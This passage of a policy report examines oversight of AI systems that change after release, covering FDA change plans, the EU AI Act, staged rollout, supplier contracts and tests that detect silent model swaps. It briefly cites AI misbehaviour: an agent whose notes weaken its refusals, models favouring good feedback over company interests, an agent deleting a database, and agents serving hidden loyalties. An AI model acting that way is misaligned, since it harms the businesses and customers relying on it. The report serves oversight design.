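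The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. An earlier edition, from December 2024, recommends that the list of changes be short and that each change be specific enough to test. It also recommends that the maker set the pass marks in advance and state how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

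Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adapting the device to a group of patients for whom the maker previously had too little data. All changes must stay within the device's intended use. If the maker departs from the plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can have it seized or go to court to stop its sale. Changing the plan usually requires a new application.

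The FDA gives the hypothetical example of an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the retrained monitor must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must stay within a set margin of the original device's. If it meets both conditions, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again.

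In another version of the example, the retrained monitor turns out to predict emergencies before they begin. This is an improvement, but the plan did not mention it and contains no test for it, so the maker would have to submit a new application before marketing the monitor for that purpose.

Because the maker compares the retrained monitor with the original device, small losses of sensitivity cannot build up over several updates. Similarly, a maker can seek clearance for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version from before those changes, unless the FDA has cleared the changed version in a later application.

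One authorised device, Fibresolve, has already gone through such an update. The program helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only CT scans. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the program reverts to version 1 when this information is missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The research team included staff of the company that makes Fibresolve.

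| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the program identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it whom the program correctly ruled out | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan required the company to show that version 2 had not fallen 10 points or more below version 1 on either measure. Version 2 passed easily, though the gain in the first row is three patients and could be due to chance. The margin is generous for a program that finds only 41% of cases, since a 10-point drop would lose about a quarter of its detections. If the company compared each version only with the one before, a few updates could make the program nearly useless and still pass. The comparison with version 1 prevents this, as do the fixed minimums each version must beat, 30% on the first measure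 and 80% on the second.

Using the same patients each time makes small differences between versions easier to see. But if a company tests many versions on the same patients and keeps whichever scores best, it will gradually select versions that happen to suit those patients. The FDA asks applicants how they will prevent this. Fibresolve's developer trained both versions on patients outside the test group.

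Most makers have not yet used change plans. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had one, or 16.7%. That figure may understate current interest, since the FDA finalised its guidance only that December. Healthcare Dive reported at the time that AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning that they did not keep learning in use. The plans have therefore had little testing on systems that change as often as an AI agent with a memory. The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically, and suggests that makers limit how far such changes can go.

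### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. Before putting such a system on the market, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a later change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider "pre-determined" at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

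This definition is narrower than ESMA's, which covers any change that may alter behaviour. If the EU Act's test applied to the retailer's agent, a rise in its refund approval rate from 60% to 66% would probably not require a new assessment, because the agent would still be deciding refunds and might still meet every requirement.

The two systems of advance approval also differ in who reviews the plan. In the United States, the FDA reviews it before the device goes on sale. Under the EU Act, providers assess their own systems for most of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education. A provider can therefore write a plan, judge it adequate and later decide that an update falls within it, without outside review. An authority can still challenge those decisions afterwards.

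Article 72 of the Act also requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still complies. In principle, this covers unplanned changes and small changes that add up. However, the companies that use the system hold much of the data, and the article sets no level of change at which monitoring must lead to a new assessment. The Commission has promised practical guidelines on monitoring and substantial modification, according to a document on IPEX, a website through which EU parliaments exchange information.

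The rules on modification are among the postponed high-risk duties. The postponement came in the Digital Omnibus on AI, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the day it took effect. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, lists these dates:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
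|---|---|
| Systems for the uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The monitoring duty may already apply to some products. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* reports that Article 72 took effect on 2 August 2026 for AI in one group of Annex I products. That date is hard to reconcile with the Parliament's timeline, so makers of those products cannot safely assume they have until 2028.

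The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement, which would make it easier to judge whether an update affects compliance. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, and the rest were still in development.

### Planning the changes of an open-ended agent

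A change plan suits the intensive-care monitor because the monitor does one job and doctors can establish afterwards whether each alarm was right. An AI agent may do many jobs, some of which have no agreed right answer. How much of its future can a plan cover? The refund agent is a fairly easy case, since it has one main task, but even there the answer depends on the type of change:

| Change to the refund agent | Could a plan cover it? |
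|---|---|
| Retraining on recent refund decisions | Yes. The retailer can fix a set of test cases, agree the right answers and set a maximum error rate. |
| A new model from the same supplier | Partly. The retailer can choose the tests, but the model may have abilities that they do not cover. |
| Notes that the agent adds to its memory | Partly. The retailer can limit what the agent stores and test it with its notes loaded. |
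| A tool for writing and running code | No. The tool allows actions that nobody considered when choosing the tests. |

The case in the second row resembles that of the monitor that learned to predict emergencies. Developers often discover a new model's abilities only after training it, and an ability that helps an agent with refunds may also help it bypass a spending limit. Requiring a new review whenever tests reveal an ability the plan does not mention would at least cover the abilities that the tests find.

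To cover changes in an agent's memory, a plan would have to require testing the agent after weeks of work. If the plan had set a minimum refusal rate, Shao and colleagues' coding agent could have passed the test with an empty memory and failed the same test with its notes loaded.

A plan can describe an agent's limits more easily than its behaviour. The retailer cannot list everything the agent will say to customers over the next year, but it can state that no update will let the agent pay out more than €200 without a person's approval, open a customer's bank details or change its own permissions. These limits restrict the harm an untested change can do. An updated agent can still make bad decisions within them, so the retailer also has to test a sample of the agent's decisions.

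None of this works well for a general assistant that will attempt whatever the user asks. Its intended purpose is so broad that hardly any update could change it, so the half of the EU's definition of a substantial modification that concerns changes to intended purpose would almost never apply. The provider also could not choose a short list of tests that represents all the assistant's tasks. Gardhouse and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that the Act relies on being able to draw a boundary around a system when it goes into use. They also note that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. A provider may never have to decide whether an update is a substantial modification unless it intends its assistant for a high-risk use.

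A company can still reduce the problem by approving a general assistant for one task at a time. A bank might allow it to summarise loan applications and treat any further task as a material change. The bank then has a specific task to test, but it gives up some of the flexibility that makes a general assistant attractive.

### Checking before training, before release or afterwards

A regulator that has decided which updates to check must also decide when to check them. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) compares three points at which it can step in. Before training, it can ban certain inputs, such as an applicant's race. Between training and release, it can examine the finished model. After release, it can look at the results and impose penalties for bad ones.

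Bans on inputs are easy to enforce, but the regulator has to write them before anyone knows what the model will look like. Punishing bad results is also fairly easy, but a company can get bad results through bad luck. Between these two stages, the regulator can test an algorithm's decision rule before it affects anyone. This is hardly possible with human decision-makers, because nobody can write down in full how a loan officer will decide next month's applications.

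Gillis and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a lender whose options include a risky and a conservative rule for granting loans. The economy is equally likely to turn out strong or weak. In a strong economy, both the lender and the regulator are happy with the risky rule. In a weak one, the lender still earns more from the risky rule, but the regulator prefers the conservative rule because some borrowers will be unable to repay.

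When the lender trains its model, the data give some information about the economy. A quarter of the time they show that it will certainly be weak. The rest of the time they show that it will probably be strong, with a chance of two in three. The regulator would like the lender to use the conservative rule only when the data show certain weakness. Each regime gives the regulator a different expected payoff, where *c* is the cost of examining a model:

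| What the regulator does | What the lender does | Regulator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always uses the risky rule | 2 |
| Bans the lender from using the information about the economy | Always uses the risky rule | 2 |
| Imposes a heavy penalty whenever loans turn out badly | Always uses the conservative rule | 2 |
| Examines every model before release | Uses the rule the regulator wants | 2.75 − *c* |
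| Examines the model only if loans turn out badly | Uses the rule the regulator wants | 2.75 − *c*/4 |

The heavy penalty backfires because it makes the lender too cautious, even when the economy will probably be strong. Examining every model is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.75. The last option, examining a model only after things go wrong, is cheaper. The lender picks the right rule because it knows the regulator will examine its model if things go wrong, and the regulator pays for an examination only in the quarter of cases where they still do, through bad luck.

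These results depend on the numbers in the example. As Gillis and colleagues acknowledge, a lighter penalty could rule out risky lending only when the data show certain weakness. In this example, that penalty would give the regulator the full 2.75 without any examination, but only if the regulator set it at the right size. The model also has only one round of training and one release. A company that retrains its agent every week reaches the middle stage 52 times a year, and the regulator would incur *c* each time. Frequent updates therefore favour examining the agent only after a bad result.

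However, examining a model after release works only under two conditions. The company must keep a copy of each version to examine, and the harm must be something that a penalty can deter and the company can afford to make good. A small firm whose agent could wipe out a customer's records may not have enough money to pay the penalty or compensate the customer. For that firm, an examination before release is worth its cost, at least for updates that give the agent new permissions.

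The line between training and release is often unclear. Gillis and colleagues mention companies that test a model repeatedly on a small scale before launching it. Some of these tests may already affect real people, so a rule that requires an examination "before deployment" has to define when deployment begins.

### Releasing updates more slowly

Another approach is to limit how much damage an update can do before anyone has judged it. In a staged release, the company gives the new version a small share of the work and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the refund agent handles 10 requests a second, and its operators send 1% of them to the new version on the first day. The new version then handles 8,640 requests that day instead of 864,000, so if it decides every one badly, the staged release cuts that day's harm by 99%.

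The same arithmetic limits what the company can learn. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 will almost certainly occur during the first day, and the company will notice it if it has a working test for that fault. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 has only an 8% chance of occurring that day, but it would occur about nine times a day after full release. The company would have to keep the new version at 1% for about 35 days to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer fault at least once.

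Some faults appear only over time or at a larger scale. An agent that picks up bad habits from its notes may behave well for the first few weeks. A trading program may be harmless when it handles 1% of a firm's orders but disruptive when it handles all of them, because its orders then move the market.

Rollback means returning to the previous version when the new one fails. It can shorten the stopping delay to minutes, since engineers do not have to understand a fault before they remove it. The FDA asks makers whether they have criteria or a plan for rollback. For an AI agent, the company has to restore the old memory as well as the old model, or the agent may keep its new habits. The company cannot do this if the supplier has withdrawn the old model. Rollback also does not undo past actions, so restoring PocketOS's coding agent to an earlier version would not have brought back the database.

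A compulsory waiting period would slow updates further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He wants the wait to be part of a law that would also require risk assessments and outside testing, but he opposes a general pause. Under his proposal, a company's own use of a model would need checking, because otherwise the model might help build its successor before outsiders had examined it.

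A wait of 60 to 90 days is long enough for a rapid internal review, which takes six weeks, and for some of the simplest outside audits, which take a few weeks to a few months. It is too short for audits that need many months. The wait is useful only if evaluators get access at the start and somebody can extend it when they find a problem. Otherwise the company could just wait until the period ends.

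Requiring a waiting period only for "much stronger" models also raises the problem of small changes, because a company could train a series of models, each slightly stronger than the last, and never have to wait. Lawmakers could prevent this in the same way as the retailer, by comparing each model with the last one that went through a waiting period. They would still need a measure of strength that companies could not easily manipulate.

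Delaying an update also has drawbacks. Patients wait longer for a better diagnosis, and companies that wait may lose customers to competitors in countries without the rule. The old version can become less suitable in the meantime, because its users and their requests keep changing.

The harm from delay is most obvious when an update fixes a security flaw. Suppose attackers can exploit a flaw in the refund agent to steal money, and one request in 10,000 is a successful theft. At 10 requests a second, that is about 86 thefts a day. A two-week retest would allow about 1,200 more thefts from customers or the retailer, and a 90-day wait would allow nearly 7,800. Amodei's proposal concerns the use of new models to build others, so it would not in itself delay a fix like this. But a rule that delayed every material change would often delay such a fix, because many changes to an agent's security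 settings are material.

Change control therefore needs an emergency route. The retailer could release the fix at once, run the full tests within a few days, and switch off the affected function if the fix fails them. It could lower the agent's spending limit while the tests run. Companies would be tempted to use this route for ordinary updates, so the rules should limit it to changes that close a known flaw and should require the company to record the flaw. The fix should also count towards the total change since the last approved version, because a security fix can alter an agent's other decisions as much as any other update.

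## Contracts with suppliers whose systems change after signing

Change control works best when the company that relies on an agent also decides when to update it. But many companies rent the agent, or the model behind it, from a supplier that can change it at any time. Their contract determines whether they hear about a change and whether they can test or refuse it.

### How a contract controls conduct

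Suppose the online retailer rents its refund agent from a software supplier. Five parts of the contract affect how the agent behaves:

- The **specification** describes what the agent must do, such as decide refund requests according to the retailer's returns policy.
- A **warranty** is a promise that something is true, for example that the supplier has tested the agent against the specification.
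- A **service level** is a measurable target, such as being available 99.9% of the time.
- An **audit right** lets the retailer or its auditor inspect the supplier's records and tests.
- A **remedy** is what the retailer gets if the supplier breaks a promise, such as a repair, a discount, damages or the right to end the contract.

The usual service levels are a poor fit for agents, because an agent can be available 99.9% of the time and still refuse valid refund requests. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)*, a law firm's guide, suggests that suppliers may have to watch for harmful or unexpected outputs, and pause or retrain the model even when the service is available. A retailer could also have its staff decide 1,000 randomly chosen requests again each week, and require the agent's decisions to match theirs in at least 98% of cases.

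The usual remedies are slow. Many contracts include a cure period, often 30 days, in which the supplier can correct a breach before the customer may end the contract. That is reasonable when a delivery is late, but far too long when a fast-adapting agent causes the breach.

### Who decides when the contract has a gap

Even a careful specification leaves cases out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons that economists and lawyers have found. The parties may not foresee a case, or may decide that writing a term for it would cost too much. They may leave out facts that a court could not verify. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later and can then renegotiate or let a court decide.

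In the 1980s, the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore studied how the parties should handle such gaps. The parties can agree in advance on who will decide whatever the contract leaves open. The economists' main example was ownership, since a factory's owner may decide on any use of it that the contract does not cover. They concluded that this right should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract have the larger effect on joint profit.

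For the refund agent, that suggests dividing the decisions between supplier and retailer. The supplier should decide what to build because it knows how to improve the model, while the retailer, which knows its customers and deals with their complaints, should decide which version handles their requests and when to stop it. However, the supplier may then have to maintain old versions for retailers that refuse the new one, and a retailer could reject a useful update merely to bargain for a lower price.

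The original contract also affects later bargaining. A retailer that can stop the agent today is in a stronger position to demand a repair than one that must wait 30 days. But a contractual right to stop the agent is not enough if the retailer has no records of what the agent is doing and no access to the switch. In the distinction Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on, that retailer has formal authority, the right to decide, but not real authority, the ability to carry the decision out.

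### Where the comparison with human contracts fails

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the same theory to the AI system. They compare a contract to a reward function, the score that a system learns to maximise, and argue that designers cannot write a complete reward function, just as lawyers cannot write a complete contract. In one example, a robot earns points for carrying boxes across a room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function does not cover vases. A person with an equally incomplete contract would walk around the vase, knowing that an employer, a court or other people would object to breaking it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn and count that against taking them.

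The vase example is dated, because today's language models have learned from vast amounts of human writing and would probably avoid the vase. But learning what people expect does not guarantee good behaviour. The models that Shao and colleagues tested often put good feedback ahead of the company's interests, and human workers can go wrong in a similar way. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair, which encourages them to recommend unnecessary ones. A retailer that pays its supplier for every complaint the agent closes might get an agent that closes complaints by refunding anyone who asks.

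The comparison fails more seriously for penalties. A person who breaks a contract can lose money, work or reputation. An agent has none of these to lose, so penalties can only influence the companies behind it, which may not know enough to prevent the fault. Reed and colleagues point out that interactions between several suppliers' components can create a risk that none of the suppliers is aware of. A supplier could then truthfully warrant that it "knows of no defects", and the warranty would not protect the retailer.

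An agent may also serve interests other than its user's. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms or advertisers whose aims influence an agent without the user noticing. Human advisers can have hidden loyalties too, but a supplier can introduce one into thousands of customers' agents with a single update. The specification should therefore forbid hidden loyalties, for example by banning the agent from steering customers towards the supplier's other products.

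### Clauses for a system that changes

A fixed-version clause requires the supplier to keep providing a named version for an agreed period, such as a year. It needs an exception for urgent security fixes and an end date that leaves the retailer time to test a successor. The clause does not prevent changes that come from the agent's own notes.

A notice clause requires the supplier to announce changes in advance, perhaps 30 days ahead. The parties have to agree on what counts as a material change, and ESMA's broad definition would protect the retailer better than the narrower one in the EU AI Act. The clause should also require the supplier to get notice from its own suppliers, because a supplier that rents its model from a developer may otherwise learn of a switch no sooner than the retailer does.

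Notice is useful only if the retailer can act on it, so the contract should include an acceptance test that each new version must pass before it handles real requests. Morgan Lewis describes "shadow mode", in which the AI runs in parallel without influencing live decisions. The retailer could run a new version this way and compare its decisions with the old version's on the same requests. This comparison would not show how customers would react to the new decisions.

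The retailer also needs logs that record each action, its time and the system version that took it. A right to inspect these after 30 days' notice may be enough for a yearly audit, but the retailer needs a continuously updated copy to investigate a fault while it is happening. A rollback clause requires the supplier to keep the previous version ready for use for, say, 60 days after each update.

Finally, a right to suspend lets the customer stop the agent at once, even if the supplier disagrees. The retailer can enforce this right itself if it controls the password or key that the agent uses to reach the retailer's payment system, because it can then cut off access without waiting for the supplier's engineers.

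Suppliers have reasons to resist some of these clauses. Keeping old versions available costs money, and according to Morgan Lewis, suppliers may prefer to divide compliance duties by who controls each process. A large bank can negotiate, but a small shop usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms. The shop's best protection may be a technical limit it sets itself, such as a maximum daily total for refunds.

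### Seventy-five million actions before the deadline

Suppose the supplier replaces the model on day 0, and the new one wrongly rejects some valid refund requests. Complaints build up, and on day 45 the retailer discovers the fault and notifies the supplier. The contract gives the supplier 30 days to cure the breach, so the retailer cannot end the contract until day 75. If the agent takes a million actions a day, it will have taken 75 million by then.

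Different clauses shorten different parts of the delay:

| What the contract provides | Fault found | Agent stopped | Actions by the faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 30-day cure period | Day 45 | Day 75 | 75 million |
| A cure period and daily checks of the version | Day 1 | Day 31 | 31 million |
| A right to suspend at once | Day 45 | Day 45 | 45 million |
| A right to suspend and daily checks | Day 1 | Day 1 | 1 million |
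| Notice, and an acceptance test that finds the fault | Before day 0 | Never started | None |

Daily checks shorten the detection delay, and the right to suspend shortens the stopping delay. The table's estimate for daily checks is optimistic, because a check can reveal on day 1 that the version has changed, but the retailer must still test the new version's decisions to find the fault, which may take several more days. Logs make that search faster. Rollback lets refunds resume on the old version, so the retailer has less reason to hesitate before suspending the new one.

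The retailer could disconnect the agent on day 45 regardless of the contract's terms, but without a right to suspend, it might still owe the full fee or break a promise to use the service. A supplier might also fix the fault well before the deadline.

Stopping a faulty system early protects a retailer better than claiming damages later. If one action in 1,000 is a mistake and each mistake costs the retailer €5, the mistakes in 75 million actions cost it €375,000. Suppliers often cap their liability at a year's fees. Under that cap, a retailer paying €10,000 a month could recover at most €120,000 and would have to bear the other €255,000. With daily checks and a right to suspend the system, it would lose about €5,000 in total.

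### What ESMA expects of outsourcing contracts

According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a firm that buys or outsources a trading algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the trading rules. Under the briefing, the firm's contract should give it continuing access to the algorithm's data, test documents and records. The firm should also be able to monitor, suspend or end the trading "without dependence on the third-party provider's consent or intervention".

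When the supplier runs the system and the firm cannot meet a technical requirement by itself, the supplier can promise in the contract to meet it. The firm still answers to the regulator if the supplier fails. ESMA also expects the firm to help set the limits that stop erroneous orders, so even a firm that outsources its whole risk management function needs someone inside who contributes to those limits.

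These expectations strengthen the firm's position in negotiations, because a supplier that refuses a right to suspend will find it harder to sell to EU trading firms. Most other customers have no comparable rule to cite. However, ESMA's guidance on outsourcing sets no deadlines for sharing records or suspending an algorithm, so the firm still has to negotiate those.

### Checking which version the supplier provides

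A fixed-version clause is hard to enforce if the customer cannot tell which version it is getting. The model usually runs on the supplier's computers, and the customer sees only its answers. A supplier can save money by switching to a cheaper model or by storing the model's weights less precisely (quantisation). A single answer seldom reveals the change, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

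Customers can get around this by comparing many answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of data come from the same source. The retailer would send the same prompts repeatedly on the day it accepts the agent and again later, and measure how much the two sets of answers differ. It would then mix all the answers, divide them at random into two new sets, and measure the difference again. Repeating this shuffle a thousand times would show how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the original. If that happens in fewer than 5% of the shuffles, the retailer has evidence that the service has changed.

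The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4% with an average of 10 answers per prompt. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a single model offered by one supplier. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the original models Meta published. These results are more than two years old, but later researchers still use the test as a point of comparison.

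Newer methods are cheap enough to run every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent each service the single letter "x" and asked for one token (a word or part of a word), along with the probabilities the model had assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the team compared their averages with a shuffling test. The method could detect a single extra step of training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues.

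The team monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download them. The team found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, while the supplier Fireworks averaged about 2.2 per endpoint per year. The team could not confirm most of its findings. Two suppliers declined to give details and two did not reply.

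Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, supplied token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a test that needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts for which the model is almost evenly divided between two tokens, because a tiny change in the model can make an answer that used to vary always come out the same. The test sends five such prompts three times each. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.9 at telling altered models from unaltered ones, for about $2.20 a year. The next best text-only method scored 0.61 at that price.

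In a live trial on 53 endpoints, this test detected eight lasting changes in 23 days. One matched a public announcement by the supplier Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. Such checks can also reveal changes that the supplier has not noticed and so cannot announce. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

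A supplier is harder to catch if it sends only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this case that works on open-weight models. The test uses a copy of the promised model to calculate how unlikely each answer would be if that model had written it, then counts the very unlikely ones. It allows for honest suppliers choosing different settings, such as how much randomness to permit. When the team made the same allowance for two older tests, including one by Gao and colleagues, neither could detect a supplier that swapped 10% of short answers. The new test gave false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 apparently honest endpoints.

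The test's power depends heavily on how closely the substitute resembles the promised model. These results are for 200 requests with ordinary, longer answers, where the customer was paying for a model called Qwen3.8-27B:

| Substitute model | Power if it answers 10% of requests | Power if it answers 25% |
|---|---|---|
| A model from another developer, DeepSeek | 100% | 100% |
| A smaller model from the same family | 99% | 100% |
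| The previous release, run by an outside supplier | 69% | 98% |
| The previous release, run by its own developer | 0% | 7% |

The last row is discouraging for customers, because a supplier may well keep using an old release for some requests. A customer can improve its chances of detecting this if the contract specifies the supplier's settings. The test then no longer has to allow for every setting an honest supplier might choose, so smaller deviations become suspicious.

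Customers who buy through an intermediary have more reason to check. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, examined 10 commercial gateways, which resell access to many developers' models. They found cases in which a gateway switched models without telling the customer, and others in which bills did not match the advertised prices. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that one unofficial reseller's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers statistically different from the official ones. It also warns that passing such a test does not certify a service, since the test covers only the sampled answers.

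*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest supplier may try to recognise test prompts and answer only those with the right model. Sending the same prompt repeatedly makes the test easier to recognise. With the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), the customer gets only one answer per prompt from the supplier and compares it with many from a trusted copy of the model. The customer needs access to such a copy, which rules out most closed models.

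None of these tests shows whether a change matters. New hardware might alter a few words of the system's output and leave every refund decision the same. A failed test is therefore weak evidence of a breach but a good reason to investigate. The contract could permit the tests and require the supplier to hand over its release records within a day of two failures in a row.

### Contracts that agents make

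AI agents can also make contracts themselves, for example by buying supplies or agreeing a price with a customer. Lawmakers and courts then have to decide whether the deal binds the company using the agent. In 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting as a template that countries can enact. According to Reed and colleagues, the Model Law makes the user of an automated system responsible for the system's transactions unless the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way.

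Suppose the retailer's sales agent should charge €900 for a laptop. If it offers one for €9, the customer should realise it's a mistake, and the retailer can probably escape the deal. If it offers the laptop for €700, the customer will reasonably assume there is a sale. If 10,000 customers buy at that price before anyone notices, the retailer loses €2 million. The exception protects companies from obvious mistakes but not from plausible ones, which can do more damage when a fast agent repeats them.

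The best-known court case on such mistakes, *Quoine v B2C2*, concerned trading programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it by algorithm. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the part of its system that collected prices from other exchanges, so its own pricing program stopped placing orders. Few other offers remained. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed money no longer had enough to cover their debts, and it bought ether, a cryptocurrency, on their behalf at the best price available.

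That price came from B2C2's program, which its programmer had set to offer ether at about 10 bitcoin each when it lacked market data, compared with a normal price of about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times market value. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms made completed trades irreversible, and B2C2 sued. Quoine pointed to a notice on its website that allowed it to cancel trades at abnormal prices. The trial judge held that the notice was not part of the contract because Quoine had not properly told its users about it.

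Quoine also argued that the trades were void because of a mistake that B2C2 knew or should have known about. The programs could not know anything, so Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted. In 2020, four of the five judges ruled that it was the programmer's, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not set the price believing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, so the contracts stood. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that there had been a serious error.

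The majority's approach suits programs that always respond to the same data in the same way, but it is much harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, because no programmer chose the price it offers. The Model Law's test avoids this difficulty because it depends on the other party's knowledge of the error, but it might not have settled the case either. Nobody at B2C2 was watching when the trades took place, so the result could depend on whether a court applied the "ought to have realised" standard to that moment or to when the company's staff saw the trades.

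### Contracts that carry themselves out

A self-executing contract, or smart contract, is a program that transfers money or other assets when certain conditions hold. It usually runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. Because the program makes the payment itself, nobody has to wait for a court to order it. The retailer and its supplier could use a smart contract to pay compensation whenever the service misses a target, or to suspend the agent whenever it fails a version check.

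Automatic suspension requires a reliable check. With a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, the highest Mei and colleagues measured on an apparently honest endpoint, a daily test would wrongly suspend the service about 25 times a year. Requiring two failures in a row, with new prompts each time, would reduce that to about twice a year but delay a justified suspension by at least a day, or another million actions.

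Self-executing contracts also carry out mistakes immediately. In 2016, investors put cryptocurrency worth about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The program let investors withdraw their share, but it sent the money before it reduced their recorded balance. On 17 June, an attacker repeatedly requested the same money before the balance changed, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. Under the fund's terms, the code took precedence over any description of it in words, so some people argued that the attacker had merely used the contract as written.

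The investors recovered their money largely because the program held withdrawn funds for about four weeks before the attacker could spend them. In that time, most of the people who maintained Ethereum agreed to alter the shared record and return the money. A minority rejected the change and kept the old record, which still exists as Ethereum Classic. Companies can build in a similar delay without slowing every transaction. The refund agent could pay refunds of up to €200 at once and hold larger ones for a day so that staff could cancel them.

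## Automatic limits on trading algorithms

Holding a large payment for a day gives staff time to cancel it. Share trading seldom allows such a delay, because an exchange can match an order in a fraction of a second, and the trade is then normally final. Regulators therefore require trading firms to run automatic checks on orders before they reach the exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading in the United States, adopted its version, the market access rule, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Less than two years later, the brokerage Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost $460 million in less than an hour because of a fault that the checks required by the rule should have stopped.

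### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces Knight's 2012 fault to Power Peg, an old function in its order router, the program that sends orders to the exchanges. The router split each customer's order into smaller "child" orders, and a counter stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

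In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange would start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed it a few servers at a time from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No colleague checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The staged release did not reveal the mistake, probably because orders with that setting began to arrive only on 1 August.

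From 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had lost its counter and kept sending child orders for customer orders that were already complete. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It ended with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

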